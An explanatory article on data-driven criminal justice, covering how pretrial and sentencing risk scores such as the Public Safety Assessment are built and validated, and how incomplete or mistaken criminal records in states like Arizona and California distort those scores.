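# Is Data-Driven Criminal Justice a Myth? Risk Scores, Flawed Records and Claims of Objectivity

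## What does data-driven criminal justice promise?

Data-driven criminal justice means basing policing, bail, sentencing, prison and probation decisions on statistics drawn from records. In the United States, police commanders consult crime counts when assigning patrols, judges read risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and prison officials use similar scores to decide how closely to guard an inmate. Supporters hold that officials who rely on instinct jail people who pose little danger, release some who pose a great deal, and cannot tell afterwards whether they chose well. Critics answer that the statistics come from the same police and courts whose judgment they are meant to replace.

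Much of the dispute is about risk assessment tools, which are formulas or scored questionnaires that estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, be convicted again or miss a court date. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news outlet, reports that nearly every state and the federal system have adopted them.

### One case, from arrest to sentence

A risk score is calculated from records, so the records come first. A typical hypothetical defendant is a 21-year-old man whom police arrest for stealing a car.

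After an arrest, officers write a report, and the jail takes the person's fingerprints and sends them to a state repository. There the fingerprints are used to start or add to a criminal history record, the official list of a person's arrests, charges and case outcomes. Soon afterwards, a judge or magistrate decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. This is the first point at which a risk score can be used. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) is an initiative that helps courts adopt one scoring tool, and its *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* describes the usual routine. Staff search local databases for the facts the tool needs, and software turns them into a report for the judge and, in most places, for both lawyers. Convictions in other states count too, so someone needs access to out-of-state histories, mostly through the National Crime Information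 Center, the FBI's shared database.

Next a prosecutor may charge the man with the offense the police recorded, charge him with a lesser one, or file no charge. If she files a charge, the court opens a docket, which records the hearings he attends and the ones he misses. The case ends in a disposition, the final outcome of an arrest or charge, such as conviction, acquittal or dismissal. The court enters the disposition in the docket and should also send it to the state repository to be stored with the original arrest, but it does not always get there.

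If the man pleads guilty or a jury convicts him, a judge must choose a sentence. In many felony cases a probation officer first writes a presentence report on his background, and in some states that report contains a second score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to several charges stemming from a 2013 drive-by shooting. His presentence report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on every dimension it covers. He received at least six years in prison, followed by a long period of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not properly contest a score whose formula the company kept secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because it regarded the score as one piece of information among many.

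Officials keep adding to a person's record after sentencing. Prison staff log misconduct and score inmates for security level, parole boards may weigh a score before releasing anyone, and probation officers use one to decide how often to call a person in. These officials need to know different things. According to The Appeal's explainer, whether someone will turn up in court matters a great deal before trial but not at all to a parole board. Yet agencies use tools designed for one stage at another. COMPAS, for example, began as case-management software for corrections departments.

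### How a tool turns records into a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to examine because its makers have published all its weights. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, created it in 2013 for decisions about whether to release or detain defendants before trial.

Building any tool of this kind starts with a large table of past cases, one row per case. Some columns hold predictors, facts about a person that the tool uses as input, such as age or number of prior convictions. One column holds the outcome label, the recorded event the tool is meant to predict, such as rearrest within two years. Statisticians train the model by choosing weights for the predictors so that their combination matches the labels as closely as possible across all rows. They then apply the same weights to new people.

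The PSA has three outcome labels. "Failure to appear" means that a defendant missed a pretrial hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons, and "new violent criminal arrest" means the same for a violent charge. Arrest is therefore a proxy for crime, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for one that nobody can observe. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the proxy tracks offending differently for the two groups, and the resulting error is called label bias.

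The foundation's researchers collected nine datasets to develop the Public Safety Assessment, which Arnold Ventures' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists in detail. Seven came from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia) and covered 189 counties and cities. The other two came from the federal courts and covered all 94 federal districts. Most later accounts round the total of 283 jurisdictions to "nearly 300." Coverage was uneven, with data from all 120 counties in Kentucky but only three in Maine.

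The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, and the researchers kept the 746,525 in which the defendant went free at some point before trial, since a person who stays locked up cannot miss a hearing or be arrested again on the street. The cases they kept describe people whom a judge had released or who had found the money for bail, so the tool's estimates for defendants whom judges normally hold are to some degree extrapolation.

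The researchers started with 960 candidate predictors in the datasets, ran a meta-analysis, tested predictors individually and then in combination, and kept nine. When one of the nine was present, missed hearings and new arrests rose by 5 percent or more, and the rate of violent arrests nearly doubled. The nine are age at arrest, a violent current charge, a charge already pending, a prior misdemeanor conviction, a prior felony conviction, a prior violent conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, an older missed court date, and a past sentence to jail or prison. They do not include race, income, schooling or address, and nobody interviews the defendant.

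Each factor then earns points, with more points for factors more strongly linked to the outcome. Suppose the man arrested for car theft also has a pending shoplifting charge and one misdemeanor conviction, and missed one hearing last year. The scoring rules in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points.

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
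|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result after conversion | 4 on a scale of 6 | 5 on a scale of 6 | no violence flag |

The conversion in the bottom row depends on cut points, the scores at which one risk category ends and the next begins. For new arrests, a total of 5 or 6 points converts to category 4, and 7 or 8 points to category 5. Two years later, at 23, the same man with an unchanged record would lose his two age points and drop a category. A pending charge, which no court has yet ruled on, adds three points to the new-arrest score, more than any other single entry, while a prior felony conviction adds one.

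A 5 on the scale is a rank, not a probability, and it doesn't determine what the judge should do. Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, such as reminders or regular check-ins, so two counties can treat the same 5 quite differently. APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls this table the Release Conditions Matrix. Judges remain free to depart from it. APPR advises that a matrix should never list detention or money bail as a response to a score, and that reports should state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure.

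### What it means to predict well

A tool needs to be validated before a court relies on it. Validation tests the tool's predictions against what later happened to people whose cases were not used to build it. The PSA's developers validated it on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions, and APPR's *Pretrial Research Summary* (2021) urges every court to repeat the validation locally and again every few years. Validation studies mostly report two kinds of result, and a tool can do well on one and poorly on the other.

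One measure of a risk score's accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Suppose police rearrest two of five defendants. Those two had scores of 5 and 3, and the other three had scores of 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a rearrested defendant with one who was not, and the rearrested defendant has the higher score in five of them (the exception is the 3 against the 4). The AUC is therefore five sixths, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

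Real tools fall well short of that. Across the validation studies that APPR gathered, the PSA's AUC ranges from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome. In Kentucky, all three scales had AUCs above 0.64 on more than 168,000 cases. In Harris County, Texas, the failure-to-appear scale had an AUC of 0.55, meaning that a defendant who later missed court had a higher score than one who did not about 55 times in 100. APPR, which exists partly to promote the tool, describes the bottom of this range as "fair" and the top as "good" by the standards of the field.

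The other result is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a tool assigns a 20 percent risk to 200 people and police rearrest 40 of them, it is calibrated at that level. If police rearrest 60, the rate was 30 percent and the tool underestimated the risk. A tool can be calibrated and still be useless for telling people apart. If the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs, is 20 percent, a tool that gives everyone a 20 percent risk has perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.5. Conversely, halving all of a good tool's estimates would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because the order of the scores would stay the same.

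In practice, the main problem is that the predicted events are rare. In the cases behind the PSA, between 4 and 11 percent of people with a violence flag had a new violent arrest while on release, against 1 to 3 percent of people without the flag. The flag does identify a group at higher risk, but at least 89 of every 100 flagged people had no such arrest. When an event is rare, false positives, meaning people rated high risk who do not reoffend, will usually far outnumber correct warnings. The words and numbers on the report can make this hard to see. The federal courts' own pretrial tool sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5, and a judge might take level 5 to mean a risk of 80 percent or more. The Appeal's explainer reports that fewer than 20 percent of people in that level face a new charge during release.

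### From parole tables to "Smart on Crime"

Risk scoring does not require a computer. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published tables that estimated a prisoner's chance of keeping to the terms of parole by adding up points for facts in his file, much as the PSA does now. Risk assessment has been part of American criminal justice since at least the 1930s, but for decades it was mainly "clinical", resting on the opinion of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer. Scoring people by formula, as Burgess did, is called "actuarial", after the statisticians who price insurance.

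Risk formulas became more prominent after 2000 because reformers wanted a replacement for cash bail, which frees those who can pay, and states wanted to spend less on prisons. The effort to cut prison spending led to evidence-based sentencing, the use of research findings, usually a risk score, in choosing a sentence. By 2014 the Justice Department could name several states that used risk assessments at sentencing, including Pennsylvania and Tennessee, according to CBS News' *Holder*.

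"Smart on crime" emerged in the same years and is often confused with risk scoring. It was a reform slogan for using punishment where it does the most good, and in August 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder made it the name of a federal initiative. Announcing the initiative to the American Bar Association, Holder criticized an "outsized, unnecessarily large prison population" (*Eric Holder Takes on the "War on Drugs," Mandatory Sentences*, 2013). The accompanying Department of Justice report, *Smart on Crime* (2013), listed prioritizing the most serious cases as its first principle. In practice this meant instructions to prosecutors. The department's *The Attorney General's Smart on Crime Initiative* lists memoranda on federal prosecution priorities, on when to charge drug offenses that carry mandatory minimum sentences, and on the collateral consequences of new rules. Holder told prosecutors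 to stop bringing mandatory-minimum charges against many nonviolent drug defendants, a rule based on the type of case that prosecutors can follow without knowing anyone's statistical chance of reoffending.

A year later, on August 1, 2014, Holder described his own initiative as "data-driven" in a speech to defense lawyers in Philadelphia (Holder, 2014, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers*). He praised CompStat, the New York police system for tracking crime and allocating officers. He said that risk assessments had helped parole boards for years and could help match prisoners to re-entry programs, which provide training and treatment to prepare people for release, but he objected to using them in sentencing.

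Holder had two objections. The first was that scores built on a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighborhood could worsen disparities that were already "far too common". Designers can meet that objection by leaving such facts out, as the PSA's designers did, though they kept age, which nobody can control. The second was that sentences should not rest "on the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place", and even a score with unobjectionable inputs would violate that principle. He feared "drastically different punishments for the same crimes". He did not reject data-driven methods entirely. In the same speech he welcomed state data-driven reforms that had cut prison populations, with men of color benefiting disproportionately, hoped that sentencing tools might yet do something similar, and asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to study them. But Holder, who launched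 Smart on Crime, plainly did not think that it committed him to evidence-based sentencing, and a reformer can support either without the other.

### The claims in their strongest form

The boldest version of the promise came two months after Holder's launch. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, ran criminal justice work at the Arnold Foundation, where she assembled the team behind the PSA. Milgram (2013), in *Why smart statistics are the key to fighting crime*, told a TED audience that she wanted every judge in the country to have "an objective, scientific measure of risk". She said every judge could use the tool because her team had built it on a "universal" data set of 1.5 million cases. The researchers could use about half of those cases, and the state-court records among them came from seven states.

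Milgram's evidence that data works came from Camden, New Jersey, which in 2007 was one of the most dangerous cities in the country. In NPR's *Anne Milgram* (2018), a radio program that replays her talk, she recalls a police meeting there where an officer wrote crimes on sticky notes and put them on a wall map. She had the department pull together its data on crime and deployment, put GPS in patrol cars and track which neighborhoods had rising crime. Murders fell by 41 percent and all crime by 26 percent. These figures compare Camden only with itself before the changes, and over the same period she also moved prosecutors from low-level drug cases to violent offenders, gangs and gun trafficking, so the figures can't show how much the data contributed.

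In its own announcement, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) was hardly more cautious, saying that the tool could "accurately, quickly, and efficiently" assess a defendant's risk and that fewer than one in ten courts then used a "data-driven, objective" assessment. Kentucky had introduced the PSA in all its counties that July. By June 2015, 21 jurisdictions were adopting it, according to the foundation's *More than 20 cities and states adopt risk assessment tool* (2015), and whole states, including Arizona, New Jersey and Utah, have since adopted it.

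In the 2018 interview, Milgram argued instead that "virtually all data is biased" and that the right standard was whether data improves on the current system. This position is much more defensible than the one in her TED talk. It no longer claims that the numbers are objective, and researchers can test it by comparing judges who have a score with judges who do not.

The older language is still in use, however. On October 29, 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, developed with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works with agencies in 19 states. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* reprints the department's release, in which its director, Heidi Washington, calls the tool "dynamic, objective". The department expects it to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately than the present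 system. A pilot began on December 1 in selected men's prisons, and the department says it will evaluate the results before considering wider use.

*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026), published in Newsweek, notes that the department's announcement does not explain how it arrived at 30 percent, what information goes into the assessments, whether staff can override them or what safeguards exist against bias. The announcement also leaves unclear whether the tool uses artificial intelligence, though Recidiviz says its wider platform does. Because the method is unknown, "30 percent" could describe very different improvements. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30 percent gain on that figure would give 0.78, which would beat every PSA result above, while a 30 percent gain on the margin over chance would give 0.63. Or the figure might have nothing to do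 with AUC, and mean that the new system correctly flags 13 violent prisoners where the old one flagged 10.

Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gave the 30 percent figure yet another meaning, reporting that the state aims to cut the risk of future violence by that much. Better prediction does not guarantee that reduction, because a forecast prevents an assault only if somebody acts on it and the action works.

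Michigan holds about 32,000 prisoners, and their security level affects how freely they move and whether they can get vocational training or higher education. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told the Daily Press about a young man who stayed in prison past his earned release date because officials had listed him as a gang member. He was released after a new review found that he had left the gang years earlier. Crampton also complained that the system works backwards, giving the fewest programs to prisoners at the highest security levels.

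The terms "objective", "scientific" and "30 percent better" combine five claims to test, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

1. The records are sound. The arrests, dispositions and sentences in a file are complete and correct, and belong to the person whose name is on it. The PSA takes eight of its nine factors from such entries or from the current charge.
2. The records measure crime. Even a flawless list of arrests shows whom the police arrested, and a tool that predicts arrest is useful for public safety only so far as arrests follow offending, and do so equally for different groups.
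3. The tool is free of value judgments. Somebody chose the outcome label, the predictors and the cut points, and somebody decided how many false positives to accept for each false negative. "Objective" implies that facts alone settled those choices.
4. The tool predicts well. AUC, calibration and the count of errors can test this directly, for whole populations and for each group within them, and so can a comparison with the judges whom the tool advises.
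5. The tool improves decisions. Judges may ignore a score, or follow it only when it tells them to detain, so the evidence has to come from what happened to jail populations, court attendance and crime after officials started using it.

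## How accurate and complete are criminal records?

Risk tools depend on the criminal records that court staff retrieve, and those records can be incomplete or inaccurate. A record is incomplete if an arrest or its outcome is missing, and inaccurate if an entry is false or belongs to someone else. Auditors and researchers have studied missing outcomes far more often than false entries.

### How a record is assembled

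The state repository that receives a person's fingerprints after an arrest usually belongs to the department of public safety or the state police. The Arizona Auditor General's *Arizona Department of Public Safety Central Repository of Criminal History Records* (2021) traces that state's process. The agency that books the person has 10 days to send the fingerprints, on an ink card or from a digital scanner, along with the person's name and alleged offenses. Each offense gets its own entry. If police arrest the 21-year-old from the earlier example on three charges, his history gains three entries, each with its outcome still to be recorded. The fingerprints link all three to him, even though a clerk may misspell his name or someone else may share it.

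Whichever agency ends the case has to report the outcome. Police who take an arrest no further should report that, and so should a prosecutor who declines to file charges. Otherwise the court reports the verdict or plea. The agency has 40 days to send the outcome, on paper or through an electronic portal, and then a clerk or a program must attach it to the right entry. If any of this goes wrong, the outcome stays missing until the department, another agency or the person arrested notices.

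A conviction may never reach the state file if police took no fingerprints at the start of the case. Goggins and DeBacco work for SEARCH, a consortium of states that studies justice information. Goggins and DeBacco (2024) questioned the officials who run the criminal record repositories in all 50 states for *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*. Officials in 16 states said that statewide police agencies routinely cite and release people without fingerprinting them for any kind of crime, including felonies. Officials in another 27 said the agencies do so for misdemeanors and lesser violations. State files also omit crimes that police never hear about.

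State law also determines which offenses belong in the file. Arizona required agencies to report every felony but only misdemeanors involving drunk driving, sexual offenses or domestic violence. The department still held thousands of other misdemeanors, which agencies had reported inconsistently, so two people with identical shoplifting convictions could have different histories. In 2022 the legislature responded by letting agencies report these offenses at their discretion, which made the inconsistent reporting lawful but did not end it. The inconsistency can affect risk scores because the PSA gives points for a prior misdemeanor conviction.

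Repository officials in 22 states told Goggins and DeBacco that they could not link 10 percent or more of the case outcomes they received to a specific arrest, and in 11 of those states the share was 25 percent or more. Officials in 23 states put the unmatched outcomes in a "suspense file" to investigate, those in 11 states put them in the file and do nothing more, and those in 22 states reject the information, sometimes alongside other steps. Nineteen states have tried to prevent the problem by putting fingerprint scanners in courtrooms, 332 in all. Another 4.2 million court outcomes were waiting to be processed in 27 states.

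### What share of arrests have an outcome?

At the end of 2022, 48 states and the District of Columbia had a final outcome on file for an average of 73 percent of the arrests in their databases, according to Goggins and DeBacco. For arrests entered in the previous five years, the average was 65 percent. These figures come from a survey in which state officials reported on their own systems. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, paid for the survey but does not treat the results as official statistics.

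The 73 percent is a simple average of the state rates, so Wyoming counts as much as Texas. The rates run from 98 percent in Iowa to 17 percent in Mississippi, where officials blamed untrained court clerks, staff turnover, illegible handwriting and court computers that were not linked to the repository.

States also define a complete arrest record differently. Thirty use "cycle matching", which counts an arrest as complete if at least one charge has a recorded outcome. Another 19 use "charge matching", which requires an outcome for every charge. If police arrest a man on three charges and the repository receives only his conviction on one, the arrest is complete under cycle matching but not under charge matching. The average therefore overstates the share of charges with a recorded outcome.

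The differences matter for risk scoring because states with very different files use the same tool. Among states that have adopted the PSA, repository officials reported these shares with a final outcome:

| State | All arrests | Arrests in past five years | Felony charges | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 91% | 96% | 96% | Cycle |
| Utah | 79% | 70% | 81% | Cycle |
| Arizona | 73% | 37% | 75% | Charge |
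| Kentucky | 55% | 23% | 44% | Cycle |

New Jersey and Kentucky apply the same counting rule, yet New Jersey's share for recent arrests is four times Kentucky's. Kentucky's pretrial staff can still search the courts' own files for information on the other 77 percent. State repositories matter most when a defendant's record is from another state. Officials then see whatever that state's repository holds or, in some cases, the FBI's copy, which is often less complete.

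Some outcomes are blank only because the case is still open. A national percentage doesn't distinguish these cases from lost reports, so someone has to check individual files to find out what happened.

### What auditors found in Arizona

To check for missing felony outcomes, the Arizona Auditor General's staff started with about 33,000 arrests or charges from fiscal year 2019 that had no outcome in the repository in April 2020. They drew 30 at random, half from Maricopa County and half from the rest of the state, and in August traced one felony offense from each. Twelve of the 30 cases had ended, but their outcomes were still missing from the repository. Eight were still in court, six had outcomes that had since reached the repository, and the department could not determine the status of the remaining four.

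Of the 30 felony records that the auditors reviewed, 12, or 40 percent, lacked a disposition that should have been there. The auditors sampled only from records that already had a blank, so the figure doesn't apply to all of Arizona's felony records. It suggests that a large part of the blanks came from failures to report and not from slow courts. Even if the 30 cases had been a simple random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from a quarter to nearly three fifths. The auditors warned against generalizing from the figure, though they were confident that the problem went beyond the cases they had pulled.

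The auditors also looked for arrests missing entirely from the repository. They searched it for all 103 felony offenses, involving 49 people, that four law enforcement agencies had recorded for June 14, 2019. Seventeen were absent, including four aggravated assaults, one with a deadly weapon and two on police officers. The auditors had chosen the agencies and the date by judgment, so 17 percent isn't a statewide rate either. Between 2007 and 2019, state prison officials told the department about more than 1,300 inmates for whom the repository had no record of the charge that put them in prison.

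Part of the explanation was a backlog of about 58,500 paper records of offenses and outcomes, stored in boxes. Agencies had sent them to the department in bulk, and its staff had yet to research, correct or enter them. Some were more than 30 years old. The unit responsible had 17 employees and 10 vacancies.

### The Los Angeles backlog

The Los Angeles County Superior Court used computers to report case outcomes to the state, but many outcomes were never sent. Staff discovered the failure in June 2025 while retiring a case-management system from the 1980s, which the court had spent years replacing. The California Department of Justice's *Los Angeles County Superior Court (LASC)*, a public question-and-answer page, puts the number of unsent outcomes at roughly 464,000, from 1965 to 2023.

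The court blamed "a lack of technical programming" in a statement that appears in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *California's Epic Record-Keeping Fail*. The software did not flag reports that failed to go through, so staff had no way to spot them. The court then compared the unsent reports with the state's database, which reduced the count, and finished the investigation by January 2026. Court officials told reporters that the failure had affected the records of more than 400,000 people, according to Pasadena Now's *LA Superior Court* (2026).

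The state's justice department says it could not see into the court's system and had no way of knowing about the error. It probably could not have known about the software fault, but when an outcome isn't sent, the state's own file normally shows an arrest with no outcome, and hundreds of thousands of these accumulated over decades. One reason nobody raised an alarm may be that missing outcomes were so common. California reported outcomes for only 63 percent of its arrests in the 2022 survey.

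The backlog contained 147,631 felony convictions, 233,003 misdemeanor convictions, 61,075 felony dismissals and 22,238 misdemeanor dismissals. The missing convictions, 82 percent of the total, would make people look less risky to anyone counting prior convictions. The missing dismissals cause the harm to defendants that critics of criminal records usually stress, since a dismissed charge without its outcome looks as if it might still be open. The state expected to process most of the backlog automatically within six weeks and to spend months on the most difficult tenth.

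New court software can introduce new errors. In Alameda County, also in California, the public defender filed identical motions in more than 2,000 cases, asking the court to fix the system it had just installed. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that his office had listed 51 cases of errors, including arrests on warrants that a judge had already recalled and people held in jail past their release dates. The list comes from defense lawyers and gives no error rate.

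### Records that belong to someone else

State repositories identify people by fingerprint, which protects fairly well against confusing one person with another. Mix-ups are more likely when an official has to fill a gap from court files, which identify people by name and date of birth. The Arizona auditors noted that piecing a history together this way is slow and less reliable.

The best-known measurement of the effects of name matching comes from the private market. In *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) studied 101 people in New Jersey who had at least one past criminal charge. They obtained each person's official state record, a background check from a federally regulated company, and a report from an unregulated "people search" website. They interviewed the participants and counted the discrepancies between the private reports and the state record, which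 they treated as correct.

The regulated checks showed at least one false positive, meaning a charge that did not appear in the state record, for 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated reports did so for 50 percent. The regulated checks also missed at least one charge for 90 percent of participants, and the unregulated reports for 92 percent. According to Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, the regulated companies missed 672 of the 1,323 charges in the state files, and the unregulated websites missed 1,065.

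Stewart attributes much of this to how the companies match records, using names, aliases and birth dates. They "end up lumping people together who are not the same person", he explains in the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*. One participant, who had two drug convictions from decades earlier, had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a long record. The other man's charges, including attempted murder, were attributed to the participant for years, which helped explain why he struggled to find a decent job.

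These are private background checks of the kind that employers and landlords buy, not the files that courts usually score, so the 60 percent figure does not directly measure how often a judge sees a wrong record. The study's design assumes that the state record is the better one, and New Jersey's records are among the most complete in the country. The participants also came through legal aid organizations, and people who seek legal help may have more trouble with their records than most. The study is relevant to courts in a narrower way, because it shows how badly records can go wrong when they are matched by name.

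The state repositories themselves contain some false entries, but nobody has published a comparable national audit of them. The Arizona department handled 102 challenges from people disputing their own records between December 2020 and January 2021. That number depends on how many people check their records and file a challenge. In California, people must submit fingerprints and pay $25, unless the state waives the fee, to get a copy of their record, and they can dispute an entry only after the copy arrives.

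### Who has a reason to correct a mistake?

The American law professors Logan and Ferguson argue in *Policing Criminal Justice Data* (2016) that such errors last because the agencies responsible have little reason to remove them. They call the individual entries "small data", the single facts on which any larger data-driven system depends, and argue that improving these entries would benefit the whole of criminal justice.

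Elizabeth Joh, also a law professor, sets out their reasoning in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. If a clerk enters a warrant under the wrong name and police arrest an innocent woman, she may face a search, a night in jail and an arrest record, while the agency that made the error loses very little. She could ask a court to exclude any evidence the police found, but the Supreme Court has narrowed that remedy where officers made a mistake in good faith. She could sue, but qualified immunity, which shields officials from many civil claims, usually protects the police. Few people have the time, money or expertise to challenge a government database. Logan and Ferguson therefore want outside pressure, including mandatory audits backed by the federal money that state databases already depend on, and stronger remedies under state law.

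Despite their errors, private companies face more legal pressure than the state does. Accurso points out that people can dispute a regulated background check and that federal law penalizes companies that fail to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, while state workers who compile the official files have broad immunity.

Officials have reasons to want good records. Prosecutors need prior convictions to seek longer sentences for repeat offenders, and the Arizona auditors presented the missing records mainly as a danger to the public. But the agency that needs a case's outcome is seldom the one that had to report it. A court clerk who fails to report a conviction can create a problem for a prosecutor in another county five years later.

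### How far has the government repaired the records?

One reply to Logan and Ferguson is that American officials have worked on the problem for four decades. In *Data Quality of Criminal History Records*, a report for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, Belair (1985) reviewed 20 years of research and case law and drew on a meeting of 31 experts. He concluded that missing case outcomes were a far more serious problem than false entries. He also found that the repositories lacked the legal authority and money to make other agencies report, and that the problem probably had no single cause. Most states had standards, but the standards were vague and the penalties were not credible.

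SEARCH has surveyed the state repositories 17 times since 1989. In 1995 the federal government began the National Criminal History Improvement Program, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Improving Access to and Integrity of Criminal History Record* (2005) credits the program with better and more accessible records. Almost all state records are now electronic. The average share of arrests with a recorded outcome rose from 68 percent in 2018 (Office of Justice Programs, *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems*) to 69 percent in 2020 (SEARCH, *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2020*) and 73 percent in 2022.

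This evidence refutes the idea that nobody in government cares, but it is weaker evidence that the records have become sound. The survey advises caution in comparing years, partly because some states now know more about their own files than they used to. The states included in the average also change, and because each state counts equally, losing one poor performer can raise the average by about a point.

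The rates for recent arrests are more troubling. If states had fixed their reporting, their newest records should be the most complete, but only seven states and the District of Columbia reported a higher rate for the past five years than for their whole database. Open cases lower the recent rates, but most prosecutions end well within five years, so open cases can hardly explain the gap between Arizona's overall rate of 73 percent and its recent rate of 37 percent, or between Kentucky's 55 percent and 23 percent.

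The Arizona Auditor General's *36-Month Followup of Report 21-110* (2025) describes real progress in the three years after an outside audit. The department assigned 10 employees to its backlog of 58,500 records and eliminated it by May 2024. In 2024 it also wrote to 212 agencies, telling each one what share of its arrests and charges from the previous year lacked an outcome, and it has helped 76 agencies move to electronic reporting. The department told auditors that agencies were reporting more outcomes than before, but it did not provide documents to show this when asked. It still does not audit some city and municipal courts itself, and for those courts it relies on the state Supreme Court's administrators to pass on the lists of missing outcomes.

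The Arizona follow-up supports Logan and Ferguson's remedy as much as it supports the government's reply. The state worked through decades-old paper records in under three years after auditors published the number and promised to follow up. Federal grants could apply similar pressure across the country, depending on their conditions. According to the form for the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2024*, completing the survey is a special condition of the improvement grants, and a state can meet that condition even if it reports a rate of 17 percent.

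### What automation repairs and what it leaves

Belair counted automation among the most important remedies, and the best recent test of it is the automatic clearing of criminal records. Every state lets people petition to have some records cleared, but few succeed, because the process is slow and costly and many eligible people don't know it exists. About half the states now require officials to clear certain records automatically. In *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*, Chien (2025) examined government records and thousands of commercial background checks to see whether entries that should have been cleared still appeared. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, paid for the study.

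Chien focused on older laws that cover cases without a conviction. On average, 2 percent of background checks in the states she studied still included a record that the law restricted, far fewer than in comparable states without such laws. These records appeared less often after the rules changed, and from the size of the drop she inferred that officials had cleared about two thirds or more of the eligible records. By comparison, petitions typically reach fewer than one eligible person in ten. Between 47 and 60 percent of people with eligible charges had only eligible charges, so the laws could clear their whole record.

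That still leaves up to a third of eligible records in place, and Chien found some that remained visible in both a court database and private checks. Companies that bought a record before a court sealed it may keep their copy. Clearance also helps defendants less than job applicants, because police and other officials often keep access to records that employers can no longer see, though 26 states limit access to sealed records to repository staff, according to Goggins and DeBacco.

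The early evidence also comes from an easier task than clearing old convictions, which requires a program to work out whether someone has finished a sentence and stayed out of trouble since. States have struggled with this. Utah paused its program in 2024 to work through a backlog. In Connecticut, 13,600 people had benefited by 2024, compared with an expected 80,000, because of outdated technology and unresolved legal questions.

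A program that automatically clears dismissed charges also depends on reporting, because it can act only on dismissals that a court has sent. If it had run on California's state file at any time before 2025, it would have missed all 83,313 unreported dismissals in Los Angeles.

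## What happens to a risk score when something behind it is wrong?

When a court scores a criminal record, an error in the record becomes an error in a number. How far the number moves depends on the formula, and whether the change matters depends on how close the person was to a cut point. An invented tool shows the arithmetic. It has a single predictor, the number of prior convictions, and calculates risk in two steps:

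z = −1.5 + 0.35 × priors

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The formula for z starts at −1.5 and adds 0.35 for each conviction. The risk formula then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, using the constant e, which is about 2.718. Many real tools work this way but use more predictors. Suppose the court treats anyone at 50 percent or above as high risk.

| Priors counted | z | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | 18% |
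| 2 | −0.80 | 31% |
| 3 | −0.45 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 12 | 2.70 | 94% |

A woman with three convictions has an estimated risk of 39 percent. If a clerk also counts two charges that a court dismissed, her estimate rises to 56 percent and she crosses the cut point. The same mistake would raise the estimate from 18 to 31 percent for a person with no convictions and from 88 to 94 percent for a person with ten, but neither would change category. Missing convictions lower the estimate. Someone with five convictions, two of which never reached the state file, gets 39 percent instead of 56.

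A single wrong record can change a points-based risk score by several points. The 21-year-old car theft suspect in the earlier example had seven points on the PSA's new-arrest scale, three of them for a pending shoplifting charge. If a court had dismissed that charge without reporting it, his correct total would be four, which would put him at least two of the six risk categories lower.

### Why a validation study can miss the errors

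Validation can miss mistakes like these because the people who test a tool usually rely on the same kind of records as the people who built it. In another invented case, 1,000 people have files that show five priors. The files are right for 800 of them, and police later rearrest 60 percent of that group, or 480 people. The other 200 have three convictions and two dismissed charges that were miscounted as priors, and police rearrest 40 percent of them, or 80 people. Altogether, police rearrest 560 of the 1,000, or 56 percent.

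A statistician who builds a tool from these files will find that people with five recorded priors have a 56 percent risk. A colleague who tests it on new files with the same mixture of errors will also find 56 percent and report that the tool is perfectly calibrated. Yet the figure is slightly too low for the 800 people whose files are accurate and much too high for the 200 whose files are wrong, who belong below the cut point. The errors also make the ranking of people less accurate, so the AUC will be lower than it would be with clean files. But a modest AUC has many possible causes, so it doesn't show that the files contain errors.

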